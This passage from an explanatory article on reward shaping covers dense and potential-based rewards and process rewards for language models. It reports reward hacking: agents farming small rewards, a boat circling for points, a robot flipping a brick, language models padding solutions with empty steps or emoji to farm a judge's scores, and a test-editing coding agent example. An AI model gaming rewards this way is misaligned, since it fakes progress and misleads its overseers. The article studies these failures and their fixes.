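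*Beyond Binary* (2026) likewise found that rewarding the raw share of tests passed worked worse than an outcome-only reward, especially on harder benchmarks. Partial credit worked better than the raw share when it was adjusted for each test's difficulty and corrected in other ways.

The retail and programming results can both be right, because a correct database field is part of the finished result, whereas a program can pass many tests with an approach that will never pass them all. Partial credit also seems to work better when its levels follow performance on the task itself. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compares a graded reward for reaching successive performance levels with a sparse reward for correct format and the highest level. On a benchmark of 22 data-science competitions, a 30-billion-parameter model won medals in six with the graded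 reward and three with the sparse one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models also did better with the graded reward, but by only two competitions and one competition, respectively.

### Rewards at more steps

Wang and Ammanabrolu vary how often the reward arrives in TextWorld. They train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 episodes with two algorithms and test it on 100 new games. Before training, it succeeds in 29% of games.

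| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2.89 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1.17 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

RLOO compares an attempt's reward with the average for the other attempts at the same task, much as GRPO does but without dividing by the standard deviation. It did equally well with the two dense rewards, and better with either than with the sparse one. PPO gained nothing from training in the middle setting, but produced the best result in the table in the densest setting.

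Wang and Ammanabrolu suggest that RLOO is less sensitive to density because its estimates of how to improve the policy are unbiased. A new reward schedule also changes what PPO's critic must predict, and if the critic predicts badly, extra rewards could mislead the agent. RLOO has no critic and in its usual form treats the rewards in an attempt as one total, so more frequent rewards make that total a finer measure of the whole attempt. These explanations fit the pattern, but the experiment does not test them. Changing the frequency also changes which actions earn a reward, so the middle setting may have rewarded less useful actions.

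With 100 games, the difference between 0.41 and 0.29 under PPO is less than two standard errors, so it could partly be noise. The rise from 0.29 to 0.58 is too large to be easily explained by the choice of games. But Wang and Ammanabrolu report only one result per setting, and a second training run could differ by an unknown amount.

The choice of which actions to reward mattered in another experiment. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to handle airline customers' requests. With hand-set rewards added at each turn, the agent succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 68% with an outcome reward alone. But the run with added rewards also used a learning rate one third as high, and they attribute about 70% of the gap to that. Part of the rest arose because the added rewards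 rewarded every lookup, although lookups were almost equally common in successful and failed attempts. After they recalibrated the rewards to favour actions that distinguished success from failure, the agent reached 69.5%, only three more successes in 200 test attempts than with the outcome reward alone.

*FLARE* changes both the frequency and the source of the reward. Adding the judge's step scores improved results on all four coding benchmarks, by 2.8 points on one of them. The two training runs had the same starting model, number of rollouts and learning-rate schedule, so this gain is easier to attribute to the reward than the loss in the airline experiment was.

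### Where density helped

Denser rewards helped most when complete successes were scarce but the model could already produce useful parts of one. The rewards also had to rank failed attempts by how close they came to success. Before training, a designer can check how many groups of attempts fail completely and whether the proposed grades separate promising failures from unpromising ones. If most groups already contain both successes and failures, finer grades help less.

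There is less evidence about the size of the benefit. Among the studies that report gains, only Zhou and colleagues give results for several random seeds, and they trained for a single update, so their results don't show what would happen with longer training. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, *RSPO* (2026) found that training on a dense reward alone first raised the success rate and then lowered it, while the reward kept rising.

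## How do agents exploit dense rewards?

In WebShop, the agent's reward kept rising after its success rate had begun to fall. The corridor example shows how this can happen even when every reward marks a real step towards the goal. Training favours whatever behaviour earns the largest total reward over the episode, while designers tend to think of each reward as a judgement on a single step.

### Farming the corridor

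Suppose the designer keeps the reward of 1 for reaching the goal and adds 0.1 each time the agent goes through an onward door. Each added reward looks right on its own, because every onward door leads closer to the goal. With $\gamma = 1$ and a limit of 100 moves, the total rewards are as follows.

| Behaviour | Onward doors | Reaches goal | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 10 | Yes | 2 |
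| Shuttle between the start and the next room | 50 | No | 5 |
| Walk to the room beside the goal, return to the start, repeat | 90 | No | 9 |
| Do that for 90 moves, then go straight to the goal | 91 | Yes | 10.1 |

A round trip to the room beside the goal takes ten moves, nine onward and one back, and earns 0.9. Ten trips earn 9, but nine trips earn 8.1 and leave just enough moves to finish, which adds 2 for a total of 10.1. This is the maximum, because after nine onward moves in a row the agent must either go back or end the episode.

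When $\gamma = 1$, a larger reward at the goal doesn't stop the agent from farming (collecting the small rewards over and over), because it can farm first and still reach the goal. If the goal were worth 100, going straight there would earn 101 and farming first would earn 109.1. A designer who checked only whether the agent reached the goal would see a perfect success rate.

Discounting penalises delay, but an ordinary discount isn't enough to prevent farming here. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going straight to the goal earns about 1.9 and farming first earns about 6.1. Going straight there would be the best behaviour only if the goal were worth at least about 8.9. Lowering $\gamma$ below about 0.92 would also work, but the goal would then be worth less than half a point from the start room. Whether a reward is safe can therefore depend on the discount factor.

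Even random moves can get the agent into this trouble. An untrained agent that picks doors at random goes through an onward door on half its moves, so it earns about 4.9 per episode, more than twice the reward for going straight to the goal. Suppose one rollout in a group reaches the goal on its sixtieth move, after 35 onward moves, and earns 4.5. Rollouts that wander for all 100 moves earn about 5 on average, so in a typical group the successful rollout gets a negative advantage, and training makes its moves less likely.

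### Collecting the same reward repeatedly

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early example, in which an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward for about half of each lap, while heading towards the goal, and lost none during the other half. Circles of a certain size are also very stable on a bicycle, so the agent could keep circling without falling over.

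OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, a boat in the video game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. According to OpenAI, this was also more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

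Later accounts often present the boat as a case of bad reward shaping. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, write that the agent received a shaping reward for hitting the targets, which made going in circles the best behaviour. According to the original account, however, OpenAI added no rewards to guide the agent. It used the game's own score as a substitute for the real aim. The boat is therefore good evidence that a dense substitute can go wrong, but it doesn't show what happens when a designer adds small rewards to a correct reward, as in the corridor.

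In the corridor, potential-based shaping would stop the farming by taking back the 0.1s whenever the agent returned to the start.

### Stopping at a well-paid intermediate state

An agent can also exploit a dense reward by standing still. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time. When the only reward was 1 for each step with the bricks stacked, the agents made no progress on the full task, because random movements almost never led to a grasp followed by a stack. So the researchers added rewards for the earlier stages.

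| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

With rewards for grasping and stacking, the agents slowly learned to grasp. An extra reward for reaching the brick sped this up, but the agents still learned only to grasp. They learned the whole task only when the researchers also added rewards that rose smoothly as the hand approached the first brick and as the held brick approached its place on the second.

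While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues found that an agent sometimes avoided stacking the bricks because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. The rewards in the table show why this can happen, although the values may have been different when the failure appeared. Suppose the agent is holding the brick with 100 steps left, and that trying to stack it means ten steps without reward and no further reward if the attempt fails. Holding the brick for all 100 steps earns 25 and a successful attempt earns 90, so trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 28%. An agent that has just learned to grasp may have a much lower chance.

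An agent that could stack reliably would get more reward by stacking, so holding the brick is the best choice only for an agent that cannot yet stack. Better exploration or practice at stacking could get the agent past this stage. In the corridor, by contrast, farming yields the most reward, so a more capable learner would only farm more efficiently.

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to make an agent hurry. At each step, the agent earns a reward for riding forward and staying on the track, or a higher reward for standing in the final zone. Episodes have a fixed length and continue after the bicycle arrives, so each step saved on the way adds one at the higher reward. The riding reward depends on speed in the direction the bicycle is pointing, so riding in circles would earn it too, but an agent that has found the final zone earns more by going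 there and staying.

The corridor could work the same way. Suppose the episode always ran for 100 moves, and the agent earned 0.2 for every move it spent in the goal room after arriving, instead of a single reward of 1. Going straight to the goal would earn 19, with 1 on the way and 18 after arrival. Farming for all 100 moves would still earn 9. In the original version, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can't collect any more reward, which is part of why delaying earns so much.

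### Satisfying the measure without making progress

The Lego robot also learned to earn the grasping reward without grasping. Popov and colleagues counted the first brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that the arm had to be holding it at that height. But in one version they calculated the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent earned the reward by flipping the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues say the point was on the bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down.

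Krakovna and colleagues also describe the agent as rewarded for the height of that face, which suggests that more height would have earned more reward. But the grasping reward that Popov and colleagues list is a fixed amount for passing the 3 cm mark, so once an agent has flipped the brick past that mark, lifting it higher would not increase the grasping reward.

Flipping the brick brought it no closer to being stacked, but it earned reward because of an error in how the reward detected a grasp. Penalising the agent for losing its grip would not have corrected that error. By contrast, the boat really hit its targets, and the arm that did not stack its brick was really holding it.

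In another version, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the agent to hold the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. The agent did grasp the brick this time, but the reward was the same whether or not the grasp allowed stacking. Partial credit for brute-force programs has the same weakness.

Adding conditions can close a particular loophole. For the flipped brick, Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. They add that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions. A single reward for a finished stack also needs a correct measure, but each reward for an earlier stage adds another that could be wrong.

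### How often experts make these mistakes

Researchers published these cases because the behaviour was striking, so the cases cannot show how common such mistakes are. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured this more directly. Of the 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners it first surveyed, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The study then observed 30 people designing a reward for a small grid world. These participants, mostly doctoral students, came from four US research universities and had all used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course covering it in depth.

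The grid has food in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent should be fed on as many of them as possible. The agent is fed only if it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Once thirsty, it must return to the water before it can eat again.

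Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Participants knew the task metric and could have used it as the reward. The table shows the task metric, two participants' rewards and a reward that Singh, Lewis and Barto found effective in 2009 in a version of the task with no fixed end.

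| Reward | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, thirsty | Fed, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Participant 23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Participant 25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Singh, Lewis and Barto | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |

Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward using value iteration, which calculates the best behaviour from the rules of the environment instead of learning it by trial and error, so bad luck in training could not cause a failure. They compared the result with the best behaviour under the task metric. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of participants had written a reward that produced the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% had, so the other 53% had written a reward that did not encode the task in at least one layout.

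Under Participant 23's reward, whether the agent should leave the water to eat depends on how far away the food is. An agent that keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step. In the smaller of the study's two grids, food and water in opposite corners are nine steps apart. If the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty, it earns 0.5 per step on the way, then 1 per step for about nine steps of eating until it becomes thirsty, and loses 0.05 per step on the way back. Ignoring discounting, that is about 13 points in 27 steps, or 0.48 per step, slightly less than it would earn at the water. But on 61% of trips, the agent becomes thirsty before it finishes the walk to the food. If the food is only three steps away, the same calculation gives 0.69 per step, so the trip is worthwhile.

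### What the experts misunderstood

Booth and colleagues analysed what participants said aloud as they worked. Most participants (83%) set the rewards by ranking how good each state was. Participant 25, for example, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This seemingly reasonable ranking led to a reward of 0.3 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty. The best behaviour under this reward was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

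Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Participant 23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

In the reward from Singh, Lewis and Barto, being hungry but not thirsty also scores higher than being hungry and thirsty, but both values are negative. An agent that stays at the water slowly loses points and can earn a positive reward only by eating. A designer who ranks the hungry states sensibly can still get the task wrong by giving one of them a positive reward.

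Booth and colleagues identify this neglect of accumulation as the main cause of the invalid rewards. They base this on what participants said and did not test it by reminding only some participants about accumulation. More participants ranked states than wrote invalid rewards, so ranking alone does not guarantee a mistake. Still, the calculations for the individual rewards fit the explanation well, and the researchers note that earlier work found the same short-sighted approach among non-experts who gave feedback to learning agents.

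### Fitting the reward to the algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that does well only on its training data. They tested for it among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one was valid at least in the easy layout. They trained agents on all of each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms, and counted the final reward as overfitted if an earlier one clearly beat it with at least one algorithm. By this test, 15 of the 22 participants (68%) had overfitted.

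In one case, an agent trained with DDQN stayed fed for an average of about 28 steps per episode under a participant's earlier reward, but only about 0.2 under the final one. However, a participant counted towards the 68% if an earlier reward beat the final one by as few as four fed steps per episode with any of the three algorithms. The test also ignored which algorithm the participant had chosen, so it could count someone who had simply picked a worse reward. The 68% is therefore weaker evidence than the 53%, which comes from a direct calculation of the best behaviour.

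In a larger experiment without participants, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. With one reward, the agent stayed fed for between 2 and 10 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 43 and 51 steps with 0.8. As in the corridor, changing the discount factor can alter which behaviour earns the most reward. It can also alter how easily the agent learns, and the rankings combine both effects.

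Participants did not need a denser reward for this task, since all the available algorithms could learn from the task metric. Still, 97% of participants shaped the reward. The researchers offered a bonus for the ten best-performing agents, which may have encouraged participants to look for faster learning. When Booth and colleagues later compared 107 of the participants' rewards across four algorithms, PPO and A2C did best with the task metric, while DDQN and Q-learning each did best with a different reward.

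## Can intermediate rewards be added without changing which behaviour is best?

Farming works in the corridor because the agent keeps the 0.1s it has collected when it goes back to the start. If going back cost as much as going forward had earned, a round trip would be worth nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds

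$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Their theorem is that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. The potential can be crude or even misleading, and the best behaviour with the added rewards will still be the best without them.

### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_N$. Arriving at $s_1$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ to the return. Leaving $s_1$ on the next move subtracts $\Phi(s_1)$, which the discount turns into $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the two cancel. The same happens at every state along the way. Only the departure from the first state and the arrival at the last have nothing to cancel them, so the shaped return is

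$$G' = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where $G$ is the return from the task's own rewards. The agent's choices cannot affect $\Phi(s_0)$. If the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. If the episode does end, the designer can set the final potential to zero. Either way, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. A policy that was 0.2 worse than the best is still 0.2 worse, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well, as Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem.

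With discounting, a loop can still earn shaping reward, although it gains the agent nothing overall. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, one room has a potential of −10 and the goal has a potential of 0. An agent that stays in the room earns $-9.9 + 10 = 0.1$ on every move. Over an endless episode, the discounted total is 10, the same as the shaping reward for walking to the goal at once. Looping therefore cannot raise an agent's return above what the original task would justify, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that loops earn no shaping reward.

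Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. If an added reward does not have the potential-based form, it makes a worse policy optimal in at least one environment. It may still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, the plain 0.1 for each onward door is harmless when the agent discounts future rewards and the reward for the goal is large enough. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes potential shaping as the only additive change that preserves the optimal policies under arbitrary dynamics. A designer who knows the environment has more freedom, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out the full set of reward changes that are safe in a given task.

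### The corridor with potentials

Suppose the rooms are numbered from 0 at the start to 10 at the goal, and there is no discounting. The potential is 0.1 times the room number, except at the goal, where it is 0. Each onward door before the last now earns the agent 0.1, and going back to the start from room $k$ loses $0.1k$. The last door earns the task's reward of 1 minus the 0.9 drop in potential, which leaves 0.1. Every round trip therefore earns 0, and every episode that reaches the goal earns 1, whereas an agent could earn 10.1 by farming the plain bonus.

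An agent that wanders for 90 moves before reaching the goal earns 1, the same as one that goes straight there. The two also tie under the original reward without a discount, and shaping preserves that tie. A designer who wants the agent to finish quickly has to encourage speed through the task's own reward or the discount.

The potential of the final state needs care because an episode can also end at the 100-move limit. An agent in room 9 at that point keeps the 0.9 it has collected, because there is no later move to cancel it. Finishing is still better, since it earns 1. But if the potential were 0.2 times the room number, an agent that timed its walk to be in room 9 on the last move would earn 1.8, so avoiding the goal would be better.

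*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. Omitting the shaping reward on the final move would not help in general, because the agent would keep the shaping rewards from earlier moves. Grześ instead sets the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends. An agent that walks from room 8 to room 9 on its hundredth and final move then receives −0.8 for that move instead of 0.1, which brings its total to 0.

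The drawback of setting the final potential to zero is that every failed episode then has the same total reward, whether the agent reached room 9 or never left the start. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points this out and keeps non-zero final potentials to speed up learning, giving up the guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same.

A simpler way to prevent farming is to give the 0.1 reward only the first time the agent enters each room between the start and the goal. But then the reward for moving from room 3 to room 4 depends on whether the agent has visited room 4 before, which it cannot tell from its current room alone. The state must therefore include a record of the rooms visited. In the corridor, the furthest room reached is enough, but if the agent could visit 30 rooms in any order, there would be about a billion possible records.

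| End of the episode | Potential, zero at the limit | Potential, not zero at the limit | 0.1 for each new room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the goal | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Limit stops it in room 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Limit stops it in the start room after a visit to room 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Rewarding the agent once per room also lets it keep the rewards. This does no harm in the corridor, where every route to the goal passes through every room. But in a building with side rooms, the agent would collect more reward by visiting them all before it finished. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on the whole history of visited states. The designer could set the potential to 0.1 times the number of rooms visited so far, and to zero at the end. The agent would then receive each reward once and lose them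 all when the episode ended, so it would gain nothing by visiting extra rooms.

### Where the faster learning comes from

If the added rewards cancel, it may seem odd that they help at all. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how they do so in Q-learning. This algorithm keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking each action in each state. After a move that earns $r$, it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error

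$$\delta = r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Given the same experience, two learners make identical corrections throughout training if one receives shaping rewards and the other instead starts with estimates that are higher by $\Phi(s)$ in each state. This is because the shaping rewards and the higher estimates both add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the learner's error. The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities under most common rules, because these rules depend only on the differences between estimates in a state, and $\Phi(s)$ raises all of them equally.

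In this setting, anything shaping gives the agent could have been given to it before training began. The faster learning comes from the designer's knowledge of the task. In the corridor, an agent whose estimates all start at 0 makes no useful correction until it finds the goal. If the estimates instead start at 0.1 times the room number, both doors in room 3 start at 0.3. If the agent corrects each error in full, trying the onward door raises that door's estimate to 0.4, the value of room 4, and trying the back door lowers that door's estimate to 0, the value of the start room, so the agent can tell the two doors apart long before it has seen the goal.

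Ng and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the best achievable return from each state as the potential. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) asks why this should make learning easier, since the agent does not know in advance which actions are best. The corridor illustrates a possible answer. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and exact values as potentials, every onward door gives a reward of 0 and every back door gives a penalty of between about 0.01 and 0.10. The agent can tell which door is right from the immediate reward alone, so it no longer has a credit assignment problem. However, a designer who knew these values exactly would already have solved the task.

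The equivalence is exact only when the agent stores a separate estimate for each state and action. Neural networks instead adjust many estimates at once. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential, which in theory should make no difference, measurably changed how well shaping worked.

### When a hint provably saves experience

Ng and colleagues' theorem shows that potential-based shaping does not change which behaviour is best, but not that it helps an agent learn. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) prove that a hint about the value of each state can reduce the experience an agent needs. Rather than adding potential differences to the reward, they modify UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by giving a bonus to rarely tried actions.

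The designer supplies a rough value $\tilde V(s)$, or hint, for each state and a factor $\beta$ such that the true best value is never more than $\beta\tilde V(s)$. The algorithm makes the exploration bonus smaller where the hint is low and caps its estimate for each state at $\beta\tilde V(s)$. For example, suppose the best return from a junction is 0.9, and a door on the right earns no reward itself but leads to a room with a hint of 0.4. If $\beta = 1.5$, that room can be worth at most 0.6, so the algorithm soon stops using the door and stops exploring everything it can reach only through it. If $\beta = 3$, the limit is 1.2, which is above 0.9, so the hint doesn't rule out the door.

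Gupta and colleagues prove that the main part of the regret grows, up to logarithmic factors, no faster than

$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V^{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $\tilde V^{\max}$ is the largest hint, $|S_{\text{remain}}|$ is the number of states the hints do not rule out, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the number of episodes. A comparable bound without hints contains the number of all states and a factor of $H^2$. Hints therefore help most when they rule out a large part of the environment and when the achievable returns are small compared with the horizon.

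Their simulations fit this account. In a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on the left, the hints kept it from exploring the right side and made learning much faster. In a single corridor they helped much less, because ordinary exploration already led towards the goal. The same is true of the ten-door corridor, where a preference for new rooms is enough to find the goal quickly. The hints were also unusually good, because the researchers made them by multiplying the true best values by random factors.

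### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem describes the best policies, but an agent with limited training may never find one. Suppose the designer reverses the potential by mistake, so that it falls from 1 in the start room to 0.1 in room 9. Every onward door before the last then gives a reward of −0.1, and the back doors give up to 0.9. Going straight to the goal still earns 1 more than any failed episode. But an agent that follows its early estimates will mostly choose the back doors and may reach the goal less often than one that moves at random.

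Even a potential that guides the agent in the right direction can slow learning if its values are too low. Wiewiora notes that in goal-directed tasks, starting estimates below the true values can make the time to find a goal exponential in the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, starting estimates above the true values keep that time polynomial. The agent lowers its estimates for the actions it has tried, which leads it to try the others.

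A potential can change during training, for example when it is based on the agent's own improving estimates. Bahrpeyma explains that the added rewards still cancel if the value added when the agent enters a state is the same value subtracted when it leaves. Suppose a room's potential is 0.9 when the agent enters and is updated to 0.5 before it leaves. If the designer subtracts the new value, the agent keeps 0.4 of reward that should have been cancelled.

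Shaping also preserves flaws in the task's own reward. It adds the same constant to the return of every policy, so an exploit keeps its full advantage over honest behaviour. A coding agent that earns 1 for editing the tests would still score as well as one that fixed the bug. No potential could have made finishing the race the best behaviour for the CoastRunners boat, because circling in the lagoon earned a higher game score.

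### Progress rewards for language models

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, apply a similar idea to mathematics problems. They take a partly written solution and ask how likely a second model, the prover, would be to reach the correct answer from there. The process reward for a step is the change in that chance:

$$A^\mu(s,a) = V^\mu(s') - V^\mu(s)$$

Here $s$ is the problem and the solution so far, $s'$ is $s$ with the new step added, and $V^\mu$ is the prover's chance of success. With no discount, this is a potential difference with $V^\mu$ as the potential.

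Suppose the prover's chance starts at 0.3, and the steps of a correct solution take it to 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and finally 1. The rewards are 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, totalling 0.7. Any other correct solution to the same problem also gets 0.7, and any wrong one gets −0.3. The final potential equals the outcome reward rather than zero, so the progress rewards only make that reward count for more. If training credits each step with all the rewards that follow it, the best behaviour stays the same. Jia and colleagues prove that such progress measures, known as advantage functions, can serve as process rewards.

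The cancelling also limits how much these rewards can help. Basic group-relative training gives each attempt a single score. If that score is the sum of the outcome reward and the progress rewards, it equals the outcome reward times a fixed factor, plus a constant shared by the whole group. Subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation removes both the factor and the constant. The advantages are therefore the same as with the outcome reward alone, and a group in which every attempt fails still gives no training signal.

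Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step only with its own progress. Their update weights a step by

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the chance that the model in training reaches the correct answer after taking the step, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. A useful step can now get credit even in an attempt that fails. The prover has to be a different model, because using the model's own progress gives the same update as the outcome reward alone. It also has to be neither too weak nor too strong. A prover that fails from everywhere, or succeeds from everywhere, assigns almost no progress to any step.

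The experiments used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. Adding progress rewards raised accuracy by roughly 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone, and training reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. Earlier attempts to train with process reward models had gained only 1 or 2 points. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both sizes, so the benefit does not depend on imitating a stronger model.

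But crediting each step only with its own progress also loses Ng and colleagues' guarantee. Suppose one step gives the model a 90% chance of success and the prover 40%, while another gives the model 80% and the prover 70%. The first step is better for the model, but with $\alpha = 3$, the value Setlur and colleagues used for the larger model, the second step's weight is 0.8 higher, so training favours it. The improvement their theorem guarantees likewise shrinks when the prover's chances of success conflict too much with the model's, and grows when the prover's chances differ clearly between steps.

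The rewards in these experiments also came from a trained verifier, which makes errors when predicting the prover's chance of success. If training credited each step with all the rewards that followed, errors in the middle of a solution would cancel, as any other potential would. But when training credits each step only with its own progress, it rewards a step that wrongly raises the prediction and penalizes the later step at which the prediction falls.

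Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success instead of the change in it. The model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and only one of the four answers they print is correct. A strong prover could often solve the problem with or without the rephrasing, so the step earned a high reward even though it made no progress. If the reward had been based on the change, the step would have earned almost nothing. Correct answers would have earned more than rephrasing even under the faulty reward, but training got stuck before the model learned to produce them.

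## What happens when language models are rewarded for intermediate steps?

Language models have collected process rewards in several ways without solving the task. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists reasoning that never reaches a solution, answers with too few steps, meaningless repetition, and correct answers reached by faulty logic. Some of these resemble farming in the corridor, and others the flipped Lego brick. But here the judge is often a trained model, and the agent can learn to exploit its mistakes.

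### Padding a solution with easy steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) give an early detailed account in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5, and a process reward model added a score of up to 1 for every step. To train the process reward model, they sampled many solutions and had a model complete each one eight times from every step. They labelled a step correct if any of its eight completions reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing can also be labelled correct, because the model can still reach the right answer without using it.

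The untrained model solved 24.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. When the step scores were added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and fell further in later passes.

In one example, the problem asks for the tenth term of a sequence. The trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, but it did neither. It then wrote steps containing a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but even at 0.12, 42 of them earn more than a correct answer. The whole attempt earned about 146, which would require more than 140 steps.

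A penalty for length seems the obvious remedy. But when Gao and colleagues built artificial solutions with repeated steps, a fixed penalty per step could still rank them above the correct solution, and so could dividing the reward by length. They proposed two other rules. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

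where $s_k$ is the judge's score for step $k$. With $\eta = 0.5$, a step that scores 0.98 earns nothing and a step that scores 0.12 loses 0.38. Extra steps can then never raise the total.

The second rule, Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the score of the next step. The final step gets no process reward, and the step before it keeps its full score. If the three steps before the final one score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the four process rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. For any step except the last, its process reward and all later ones add up to that step's score, however many steps follow. This is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0 for the process rewards and 1 for the correct-answer reward.

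Accuracy was 30.3% with clipping, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. The rules undid the damage, but even with them the step scores raised accuracy by less than one percentage point over the outcome reward alone. Combining the two rules also improved the five other models Gao and colleagues trained, except for one model on one measure. All of these were small models from 2024.

### Valuing a solution by its worst step

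Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute reward hacking to adding up step rewards. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus all later ones, so each extra step that scores well raises a solution's value. When researchers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they usually compare each solution's lowest step score, because one wrong step can ruin a solution. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, also uses the lowest step score during training.

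Suppose a solution consists of a sensible plan, a faulty calculation and a step that follows correctly from the faulty result.

| | Plan | Faulty calculation | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
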